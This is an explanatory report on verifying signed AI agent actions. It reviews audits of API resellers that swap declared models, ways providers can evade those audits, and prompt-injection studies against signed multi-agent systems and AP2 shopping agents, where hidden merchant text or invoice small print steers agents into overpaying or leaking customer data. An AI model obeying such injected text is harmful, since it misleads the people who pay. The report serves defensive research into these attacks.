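| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324, another release from the same maker | 1 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer model | 2 |
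| GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o or GPT-5, the larger model | 2 |

Only the six endpoints in the first four rows look like a seller cutting costs. The four in the last two rows matched a newer or larger model than the one declared, which is hard to explain as cheating, although one reseller did charge about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash. For an auditor, these four are still mismatches, because the declared model is not the one they matched.

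When the researchers tried LLMmap on endpoints whose models they knew, it flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. The model it names is less certain, because LLMmap picks the closest model in its database even if the real one isn't there. It labelled two endpoints sold as GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model with nine billion parameters should have scored much lower. They suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well on standard tests, but Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, scored 3.33% on AIME. A stronger model seems more likely to have answered, possibly even GPT-5 with extra instructions.

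LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 84% to about 37%. The researchers guess that the resellers had reduced the model's thinking time to save money. If so, the declared name would be true, but the auditor's tests would still not predict the resellers' answers.

Zhang and colleagues chose the three resellers for their popularity and range of models. Mismatches varied from two out of eight at one reseller to five at another. The researchers don't extend these figures to the other 14 services or claim that the resellers meant to deceive anyone.

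Fifteen of the 17 services are run by individuals who don't clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Accountability is therefore weakest in the part of the market where swaps seem most common. A company that bought M from such a reseller would still have to honour its agent's approvals, but might be unable to hold the reseller responsible.

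It's hard to say how many agents depend on resellers like these. Among 92 projects from two 2024 AI conferences whose code called a commercial model, 21 used at least one reseller. Many of the authors who use resellers work in places where the model makers don't sell, so a typical accounts department probably uses them less.

### Honest services that fail the test

Zhang and colleagues also ran the equality test on the resellers, and 40 of the 66 comparisons in their table show a significant difference. This is not necessarily worse than the fingerprint result, because the test compares a service with a single reference that uses one group of settings, and an honest service may differ from it only in its settings. Variation in settings also complicated the replay checks by Karvonen and colleagues.

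*API-TAIL* (2026), a study by the company TokenRhythm, examined services that offer two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Of the 36 endpoints it could classify, ten used heavily compressed weights, documented that they add their own instructions, or ignored the temperature the customer requested. An earlier study by the same team found that a model developer's own service uses a setting to discourage repetition, which customers might not expect. That service passes the new audit only because the audit allows for this setting.

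The study's own test uses the fact that a setting affects every answer a little, whereas a provider that swaps models on some requests leaves a few very unusual answers among normal ones. The auditor runs M over each returned text and computes

*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>t</sub> − *H*<sub>t</sub>) / √Σσ<sub>t</sub>².

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> measures how surprising M finds the token at position *t*, *H*<sub>t</sub> is the surprise M would expect there on average, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is the variance. An answer from M should have a *z* near zero. The auditor then takes these steps:

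1. Choose the temperature at which the *z* scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This absorbs most of the effect of honest settings.
2. Count the answers that still score above 3.
3. Compare the count with a threshold, which comes from running M under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged endpoints that served only the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider swapped the model on 10% of requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 scenarios. In one of the other three, it never detected the swap, even with 400 requests. The substitute in that scenario was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings.

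These results don't measure how many services cheat. The researchers created the swaps themselves by mixing answers from two models. They also classed 26 endpoints as honest based on the providers' descriptions and a short probe, so they could have missed a provider that was secretly swapping models.

### How a dishonest provider can pass

A provider can choose a substitute that closely resembles M. For most pairs among 13 models, the equality test caught the swap every time, but it detected the switch from Llama-3.1 70B to the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B only about 75% of the time. It was also poor at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In the reseller study's trial with known models, it missed almost 19% of swaps. Guo and colleagues consider tests of this kind generally vulnerable to a provider that adapts to them, for instance by compressing the model.

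A provider can also mix honest and substitute answers. If it swaps one request in ten, a sample of 200 contains only about 20 substitute answers, which have little effect on an average. In the comparison by *API-TAIL*, the equality test never detected swaps at this rate once its threshold allowed for honest settings. An independent repeat would be useful because TokenRhythm adapted the older test for this comparison and was promoting its own, but mixing does make substitution harder to detect.

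Finally, the service can recognise the test and send those requests to M. The equality test asks the same question ten times, which ordinary customers rarely do. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method designed to avoid such patterns. The auditor can send each prompt to the service once, generate many answers, such as 100, on a genuine local copy of M, and rank the service's answer among them. If the service runs M, the ranks will be spread roughly evenly over many prompts. But this method also failed to detect the 10% swaps in TokenRhythm's comparison.

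Like replay checks, these tests are little use against the maker of a closed model, because they use the maker's own service as the standard. Guo and colleagues mention complaints on public forums that a model had got worse while its name stayed the same, but these anecdotes don't show whether the maker changed anything. The audits therefore provide hardly any evidence about whether a company that buys M directly from its maker gets M.

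### An audit that the provider helps with

A provider that wants to prove its honesty can give an auditor more than ordinary answers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, describe a system called SUMMARK for models that show a short summary of their reasoning next to the answer. It works like this:

1. The auditor gives each model on a list its own secret set of tokens, covering about 30% of the vocabulary.
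2. It trains an *adapter*, a small addition to the model that makes those tokens more frequent.
3. The provider switches on the adapter when the model writes a summary and leaves it off for the answer.
4. Later, the auditor counts the secret tokens in a summary and compares the count with what is normal for the declared model.

The score is *Z* = (*C* − μ)/σ, where *C* is the count, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. Suppose genuine summaries contain 60 secret tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with 40 would score −4, and the auditor would conclude that a different model had probably written it.

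With the false alarm rate set at 1%, SUMMARK detected on average 99.9% of swapped summaries for mathematics, 97.5% for general problems and 100% for code. Its lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. SUMMARK did far better than the answer-only tests, and it used single summaries instead of batches of 200 answers. However, the main experiments used only four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

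Detection fell to 79% on average when the researchers rewrote the summaries using two languages. They also trained a substitute to imitate genuine summaries, and in the worst case the auditor accepted 62.9% of its forgeries.

A provider could cheat more simply by writing the approval with a cheap model and using M only for the summary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues state that their test covers the summary and doesn't by itself certify the answer. They also assume that the auditor is trustworthy and that the provider can use the adapter but can't extract the secrets behind it. Since the provider has to take part, the method could support a certification scheme but couldn't measure how many other providers swap models.

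### People who pose as agents

The audits so far look for a provider that runs the wrong model. They would miss a host that doesn't call any model, like the one with the ten-line script, or a developer who types a message and signs it with the agent's key.

Grigor and colleagues report incidents in which developers posed as their own agents or manipulated them, based on three posts on X from 2024. The title of one post describes evidence that a developer wrote an AI's messages, another post discusses the risk of manipulation, and the third is about a grant for an AI agent. The posts may be accurate, but the paper cites no admission, court finding or independent investigation, so the incidents should be treated as allegations and can't support an estimate of how often this happens.

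There is better evidence that hosts have the opportunity to run a model other than the one they declare. Grigor and colleagues compared seven platforms for "autonomous" agents and found none that makes an agent independent of its host. On four of them, the operator controls what runs.

### The measurement that is missing

The 46% from the reseller study is the share of endpoints that failed to match their declared model, not the chance that a signed approval names the wrong model. A swap may affect only some of an endpoint's requests. If all 11 mismatched endpoints swapped one request in ten, and all 24 endpoints were equally busy, 4.6% of the answers would come from another model. The rate for signed messages could be lower because many companies buy directly from the makers, or higher because the host can also misstate the model, sometimes only by forgetting to update the certificate after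 an upgrade.

To find the rate for signed messages, researchers would have to start from the messages themselves:

1. A large group of recipients, such as the suppliers on a billing platform, keeps every signed agent message for a month.
2. Researchers pick messages at random and ask each host for the matching request and answer.
3. The provider confirms from its own logs whether it gave that answer, and with which model.
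4. Because the provider could be lying, the researchers test some of its claims independently, with replay checks for open models or with attested hardware.
5. They record the cause of each mismatch, so that an outdated certificate doesn't count as fraud.

Hosts that refuse must appear in the results as refusals, since those with something to hide are more likely to refuse.

The test also has to suit the rate. If a share *p* of messages names the wrong model, and the test has false alarm rate *a* and miss rate *b*, it flags a share

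*f* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

LLMmap's error rates, 3% for false alarms and 5% for misses, were low enough for testing the resellers, because nearly half the endpoints failed. But if only 1% of signed messages named the wrong model, the same test would flag 3.9% of all messages, and about three-quarters of those flagged would have named the right model. Provider logs or exact replay checks would work better when misstatements are rare, because they can produce far fewer false alarms.

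A sample of a few thousand messages would be enough. If 3,000 randomly chosen messages all named the right model, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all messages named the wrong one. An auditor could then reasonably accept the company's word for routine approvals. If 300 of the 3,000 were wrong, the auditor would need evidence from someone other than the company.

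## Whether proof of computation would prevent the failures seen in signed agent systems

Suppose the invoice contains a line of small print telling any AI agent that reads it to approve 48,000 dollars instead of 4,800. M follows this instruction. The company's agent signs the approval, and the provider supplies a mathematical proof that M produced it. The signature and the proof are both valid, but the company still pays the supplier ten times the right amount.

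This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*, because the attacker plants text in something the model reads. Several studies from 2026 suggest that signed agents are in more danger from a genuine model being misled before it signs than from the model being switched. The studies are mostly about the limits of signatures, but their results also matter for proofs of computation. Their preferred remedy is to check the action itself against a stated rule, such as "pay no more than the amount on the purchase order".

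### An experiment with signed instructions

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a user's requirements get lost or changed when agents pass work to each other. In the system it examines, an orchestrator agent reads the user's request and writes instructions for the other agents. Two worker agents each propose part of the answer, and a merger agent combines the parts into a decision, which the system carries out.

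The researchers generated 48 artificial tasks that a program could score exactly. In one of them, the agents choose three settings for an IT access request. If the request needs a security review, outside vendors must not get remote access. The team would prefer to give them access, so an agent that loses track of the requirement will break it by following that preference.

The main comparison was between three ways of passing on the requirements:

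- A structured list, with no check on the final decision.
- A *manifest*, in which the orchestrator copies each requirement word for word and also writes it as a rule that a program can test. Ordinary code checks the decision against every rule. If the decision breaks one, the merger gets one chance to fix it, and after that the system refuses to act.
- The same manifest with a signature, which the system checks before the other agents start work.

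The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before running any model. They planned some later parts, including tests of two more models, after seeing the first results, but fixed the plan for each part before running it.

The main subject of the study was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With this model, 69.4% of decisions under attack were unsafe when the agents used structured lists, meaning that the system carried them out although they broke a requirement. When the agents used signed manifests, 9.0% were unsafe. The table breaks down the results by type of attack.

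| Situation | Structured list | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A relay shortens the instructions | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A relay alters a requirement | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| A tool tells a worker that the user changed a requirement | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A tool tells the merger that a requirement is only advisory | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

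### What the signature did and what the rule check did

The signature reduced unsafe decisions only when a relay altered a requirement passed between agents. Without a signature, the code checked the decision against the altered requirement, and 79.2% of decisions were unsafe. With a signature, the system detected the change and took no action in 97.9% of runs. In the one remaining run, the orchestrator produced no usable manifest. Since the system completed none of these tasks, an attacker who controls a relay can still stop the work.

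Chen and colleagues treat this result as a sanity check, because a signature is bound to expose a changed text. Their runs used an HMAC rather than a signature, but they later repeated all 832 recorded checks with Ed25519 signatures and got the same verdicts.

In the other four rows, signed and unsigned manifests did equally well, so the improvement over structured lists came from the manifest and its rule check. Much of that improvement had little to do with attacks, because with structured lists Qwen3-8B made unsafe decisions in 56.2% of runs even when nobody interfered, about as often as when a tool gave the agents false information.

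The check didn't make the agents better at the task either. With no attacker, the system decided correctly in 43.8% of runs both with structured lists and with signed manifests. The check mostly turned wrong decisions into refusals.

The two models that the researchers added later, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, rarely broke a requirement when there was no attacker. With structured lists, they made unsafe decisions in 2.8% and 8.3% of runs. The rates rose to 11.1% and 16.7% with signed manifests, probably because the code enforced rules that the orchestrator had written down wrongly. Signed manifests helped these models only by stopping the relay.

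Code was also a better checker than a second language model. Given the same 61 unsafe decisions by Qwen3-8B, before any repair, the code caught 78.7% and the second model caught 59.0%. The code raised far fewer false alarms.

A proof of computation would have been valid for every unsafe decision in the table, because the declared model did produce each one. It could have exposed the relay only if someone had compared the text that the other agents read with the text that the orchestrator wrote. Checking a signature makes the same comparison with much less computation.

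### Injection before signing

The code can only enforce the rules it receives, so Chen and colleagues attacked the step where the orchestrator writes them. They added one line to the text the orchestrator read. This line withdrew a requirement, reworded it, or told the orchestrator to leave it out. The system then signed the resulting manifest as usual.

| Model | Unsafe decisions, no attack | Unsafe decisions, injection before signing | Unsafe decisions, injection with the proposed gate | Harmless requests that the gate refused |
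|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% |

Every unsafe decision under this attack came from a manifest that was already wrong when the system signed it. Making the orchestrator copy requirements word for word didn't help, because the attacker's line was part of the text it received. In an extra test with 12 tasks, GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, went from one unsafe decision to nine.

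A control experiment with Qwen3-8B gave further evidence that writing the rules was the weak step. The researchers replaced the orchestrator's manifest with a perfect one taken from the answer key, and the system made no unsafe decisions in any of the five situations in the first table. That result was partly guaranteed, because the code was then enforcing the same requirements that the scoring program used. But the share of correct decisions with no attacker also rose, from 43.8% to 60.4%. The orchestrator had often listed the team's preferences as mandatory, which caused needless refusals.

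The researchers' proposed fix is the gate in the table, which inspects the manifest before the system signs it. Its most useful test searches the request for sentences with words such as "must" or "only", and blocks signing unless the manifest covers them all. When the researchers applied the gate to their recorded runs, it blocked all 76 unsafe decisions that had followed an injection.

The gate refused some harmless requests, especially with Qwen3-8B, where it refused 22 of 48. It stopped correct work in only four of those 22 runs. Of the rest, seven would have ended in an unsafe decision, and 11 had already ended without any decision.

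Chen and colleagues describe the perfect blocking rate as a best case. They used three fixed attack templates and took some of the gate's word lists from the same templates. An attacker who worded the injection differently might get past the gate. It also doesn't check whether the numbers in a rule match the sentence quoted beside the rule.

The main tests used small models, and each task had only three settings and two requirements. The researchers didn't test a flagship model, which might resist the injected line better. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a well-built commercial agent would fail, but the tests do show that a valid signature can protect the attacker's version of a rule.

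### What AP2's mandates cover

Payment systems already use signed instructions of this kind. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets an agent shop and pay for a user, relies on signed authorisations called *mandates*. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two mandates in version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. Each mandate has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which approves one purchase.

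| Mandate | Open form | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate, for the merchant | The user's goals and limits for the purchase | Approval of one finished cart |
| Payment Mandate, for the companies that handle the payment | Limits on the payment, such as the amount | Approval of a specific amount for that cart |

The merchant first signs the finished cart. Both closed mandates contain a hash of that signed cart, so nobody can use them to pay for a different cart.

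A user who is present approves the closed mandates on a screen that no language model is supposed to control. The signature can come from the user's own credential or from a key held by a trusted agent provider. A user who wants the agent to make the purchase in their absence approves open mandates in advance, which name the agent's public key. The agent later signs the closed mandates itself, and the merchant and payment companies check that the purchase stays within the limits in the open mandates.

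(Earlier versions had an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate, and some of the studies below use those names.)

The mandates don't record what the agent read before it filled the cart, why it chose that product or which model made the choice. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports that AP2's own security document calls prompt injection infeasible to prevent. The protocol relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage, but the sample agent for users who are present leaves those limits empty.

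### Misleading a shopping agent

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, January 2026) seems to be the earliest published test of this weakness. The researchers built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. The agent ranked a product first in all ten trials when the merchant's description of it contained hidden instructions, and in none of the ten trials without them. In a separate test, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten trials. The mandates remained valid throughout. However, this was one task with one model, and the researchers counted rankings, not purchases.

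Louck and colleagues published a much larger study in September. They tested three attacks, which they call Whisper attacks, that all work through text a merchant supplies. They also built a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection).

| What the merchant's text gets the agent to do | Success rate | A-VIP's response |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user's wallet service for another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 trials | Blocks it |
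| Build a cart that differs from what the merchant displayed | 56% of 50 trials | Blocks it |
| Choose a more expensive product because of a false claim | 73.3% of 90 trials | Asks the user to confirm the extra spending |

The rates come from Google's Flash-Lite models, which AP2's sample agents use by default. They show what a persistent attacker can achieve, because the researchers had reworded the attacks to make them more effective. With the first wording, the wallet attack worked 32% of the time and the cart attack 14%.

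A-VIP stops the wallet attack by letting the agent request payment methods only for the user who is logged in. To protect the cart, A-VIP records what the merchant displayed and rejects any product, price or payee that doesn't match. These are simple comparisons, and they rejected no honest purchases in the tests.

The false claim, for example that the cheaper product is discontinued and a more expensive one has replaced it, is harder to stop. It contains no instruction for a filter to detect, and the resulting cart holds a real product at its displayed price. A-VIP's comparisons accepted all 68 such carts that the researchers tried.

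That leaves the decision to the user. A-VIP prompted the user to confirm all 68 carts, because each contained a more expensive product than the user needed. It also did so for all 16 honest requests for a premium product with no stated budget, but for none of the eight that stated one. A user who approves every prompt without checking gets no protection. The check also misses a dishonest merchant whose product is the cheapest on offer.

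The same kind of claim worked outside AP2. When Google's consumer assistant fetched a web page containing the most effective wording, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It rejected the same wording in all eight trials where the user pasted it into the chat. The assistant seems more likely to accept text from a website than from the user, although a dishonest merchant would put the claim on a website.

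A genuine model made each of these bad choices, so a proof of computation would have certified them all.

### Reused mandates and other weak points

An attacker doesn't always have to mislead the model. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues examined what happens when someone presents a valid mandate twice or presents it to the wrong merchant. An agent can also present a mandate twice by accident when it retries a payment that seemed to fail.

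In their simulation, a verifier that checked only the signature and the expiry date stopped none of the misused mandates. They then added a nonce and a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action. The new verifier stopped every attack, with an average delay of about 3.8 milliseconds. This result largely follows from the set-up, because the original verifier could not recognise a repeat. Google has since added replay defences in version 0.2. A proof of computation would need the same defences.

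In August, Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to version 0.2. One is that someone replaces the agent's language model with an unverified one, but it isn't among the eight that they rate as high risk. Those eight are:

- misleading text that reaches the agent before it signs,
- manipulated inputs to tools,
- a caller that passes for a different party,
- a fallback to communication without AP2's protections,
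- confusion between tools with similar names,
- false data in a fraud check,
- leaks between customers of a shared payment service,
- changes to the instructions of a helper agent.

A proof of computation might reveal the changed instructions, but only if it covered them and someone compared them with an approved version. It wouldn't reveal the other seven failures.

One demonstration shows how several small faults can add up. A user asks for one camera for no more than 50 dollars. An update has loosened the instructions of the helper agent that compares mandates with the user's request. The merchant claims the order may need a limit of up to 80 dollars, and its quote tool returns a matching price range without naming a payee. The agent drafts a mandate with a limit of 80 dollars and no restriction on who gets paid, and the user accepts the merchant's explanation. The merchant then charges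 80 dollars for the same camera. All the signatures are valid, but a rule that the mandate's limit must not exceed the user's limit would have stopped the purchase.

The ranking doesn't show how common such attacks are. The researchers had no complete public AP2 system to study, so they built their own. Half of each risk score depends on typical features of agents, such as using tools and planning. This may cause attacks that mislead an agent to score higher than an undisclosed change of model.

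### Proving that an action meets a rule

When a recipient has all the facts, ordinary code can check an action against a rule in microseconds. A proof becomes useful when some of the facts are private. For example, a company's bank might want to know that a payment matches a purchase order that the company prefers not to show.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* explains how to turn such a rule into arithmetic that a proof system can handle. True becomes 0, and false becomes a positive number:

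- "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)².
- "P and Q" becomes P + Q, which is 0 only if both parts are 0.
- "P or Q" becomes P × Q, which is 0 if either part is 0.
- A limit such as "*a* is at most 5,000" becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the amount *a* must equal the amount *b* on the purchase order, and either *a* must be at most 5,000 dollars or a manager must have approved it. Write *L* for the result of the limit, and let *m* be 1 if the manager approved and 0 otherwise. The rule becomes

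(*a* − *b*)² + *L* × (*m* − 1)² = 0.

For a correct approval of 4,800 dollars, both terms are 0. If the small print in the invoice causes M to approve 48,000 dollars without a manager, the first term is 43,200² and the second is 1. Because the total is 1,866,240,001 rather than 0, the company's software can't produce a valid proof. The bank rejects the payment, even though the signature is valid and M did run.

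The paper outlines the method and leaves several practical questions to a full implementation. Its author, Gabbay, also cautions that such a certificate doesn't show that the rule itself is the right one.

### Who writes the rule

Whether AP2's limits stop an attack depends on which rule is chosen. Louck and colleagues tested two of these limits on the results of successful attacks. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 payments that an attacker had redirected, and a price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices. But all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item passed the price check, because the total matched the displayed price. Catching them required a separate comparison with the products on display.

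Good rules are easiest to write for routine work. A finance department can decide once that every payment must match a purchase order, and no text in an invoice can change that rule. The company can also keep its purchase orders out of the agent's reach.

Rules are harder to set when every request is different. If users have to write exact rules each time, the agent saves them little work. If a language model writes the rules, an attacker can mislead it at that step, as Chen and colleagues showed. They suggest asking the user to confirm the rules before the system signs them, at least when a mistake would be serious, but they didn't test this. Confirmation would probably work best with a few short limits, such as the total and the payee, because users may not read a long list carefully.

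Some bad decisions don't break any rule that a user would think to write. If a shopper asks for a good camera under 500 dollars, a false claim can still steer the agent from a 300-dollar camera to a worse one that costs 450.

### Which check catches which failure

The table assumes that a proof of computation covers the declared model and its input, and that the rule check works from correct facts.

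| Failure | Signature | Proof of computation | Rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relay alters a requirement after signing | Yes | Only if someone compares the input with the sender's text | No, if the altered requirement is the rule |
| The orchestrator misreads the request, or injected text misleads it before signing | No | No | Only if the rule comes from another source |
| A false tool result misleads a later agent | No | No | Yes, if the decision breaks a correct rule |
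| Someone reuses a valid mandate | No, without a record of past use | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the rule allows only one use |
| The agent asks for another customer's payment methods | No | No | Yes, if the wallet service checks whose account it is |
| The cart differs from the merchant's display | No | No | Yes |
| A false claim leads to a dearer choice | No | No | It can flag the extra spending |
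| The agent drafts a limit above the user's own | No | No, although it might reveal changed instructions | Yes |
| The host uses a cheaper model | No | Yes | No |

The last row gives the main reply from those who favour proof of computation. The ten-line script could pass a rule check on every genuine invoice it approves, but the auditor would still be wrong to think M had reviewed them.

The Whisper attacks also give some support to this reply, because a false claim works much more often on some models than on others. In Louck and colleagues' tests, the claim worked 73.3% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 41.1% on GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Claude Opus 5. Suppose a company picks Claude Opus 5 for that reason, and its host secretly uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead. On these figures, the claim would be about 60 times as likely to work, and the carts would still pass every comparison. A proof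 of computation could expose the switch and so prevent some bad purchases that no rule would catch.

The proof is therefore most useful where rules are hardest to write, because the user depends most on the model's judgement there. But it would have to identify the exact model version, because the false claim worked only 23.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an earlier model in the same line.
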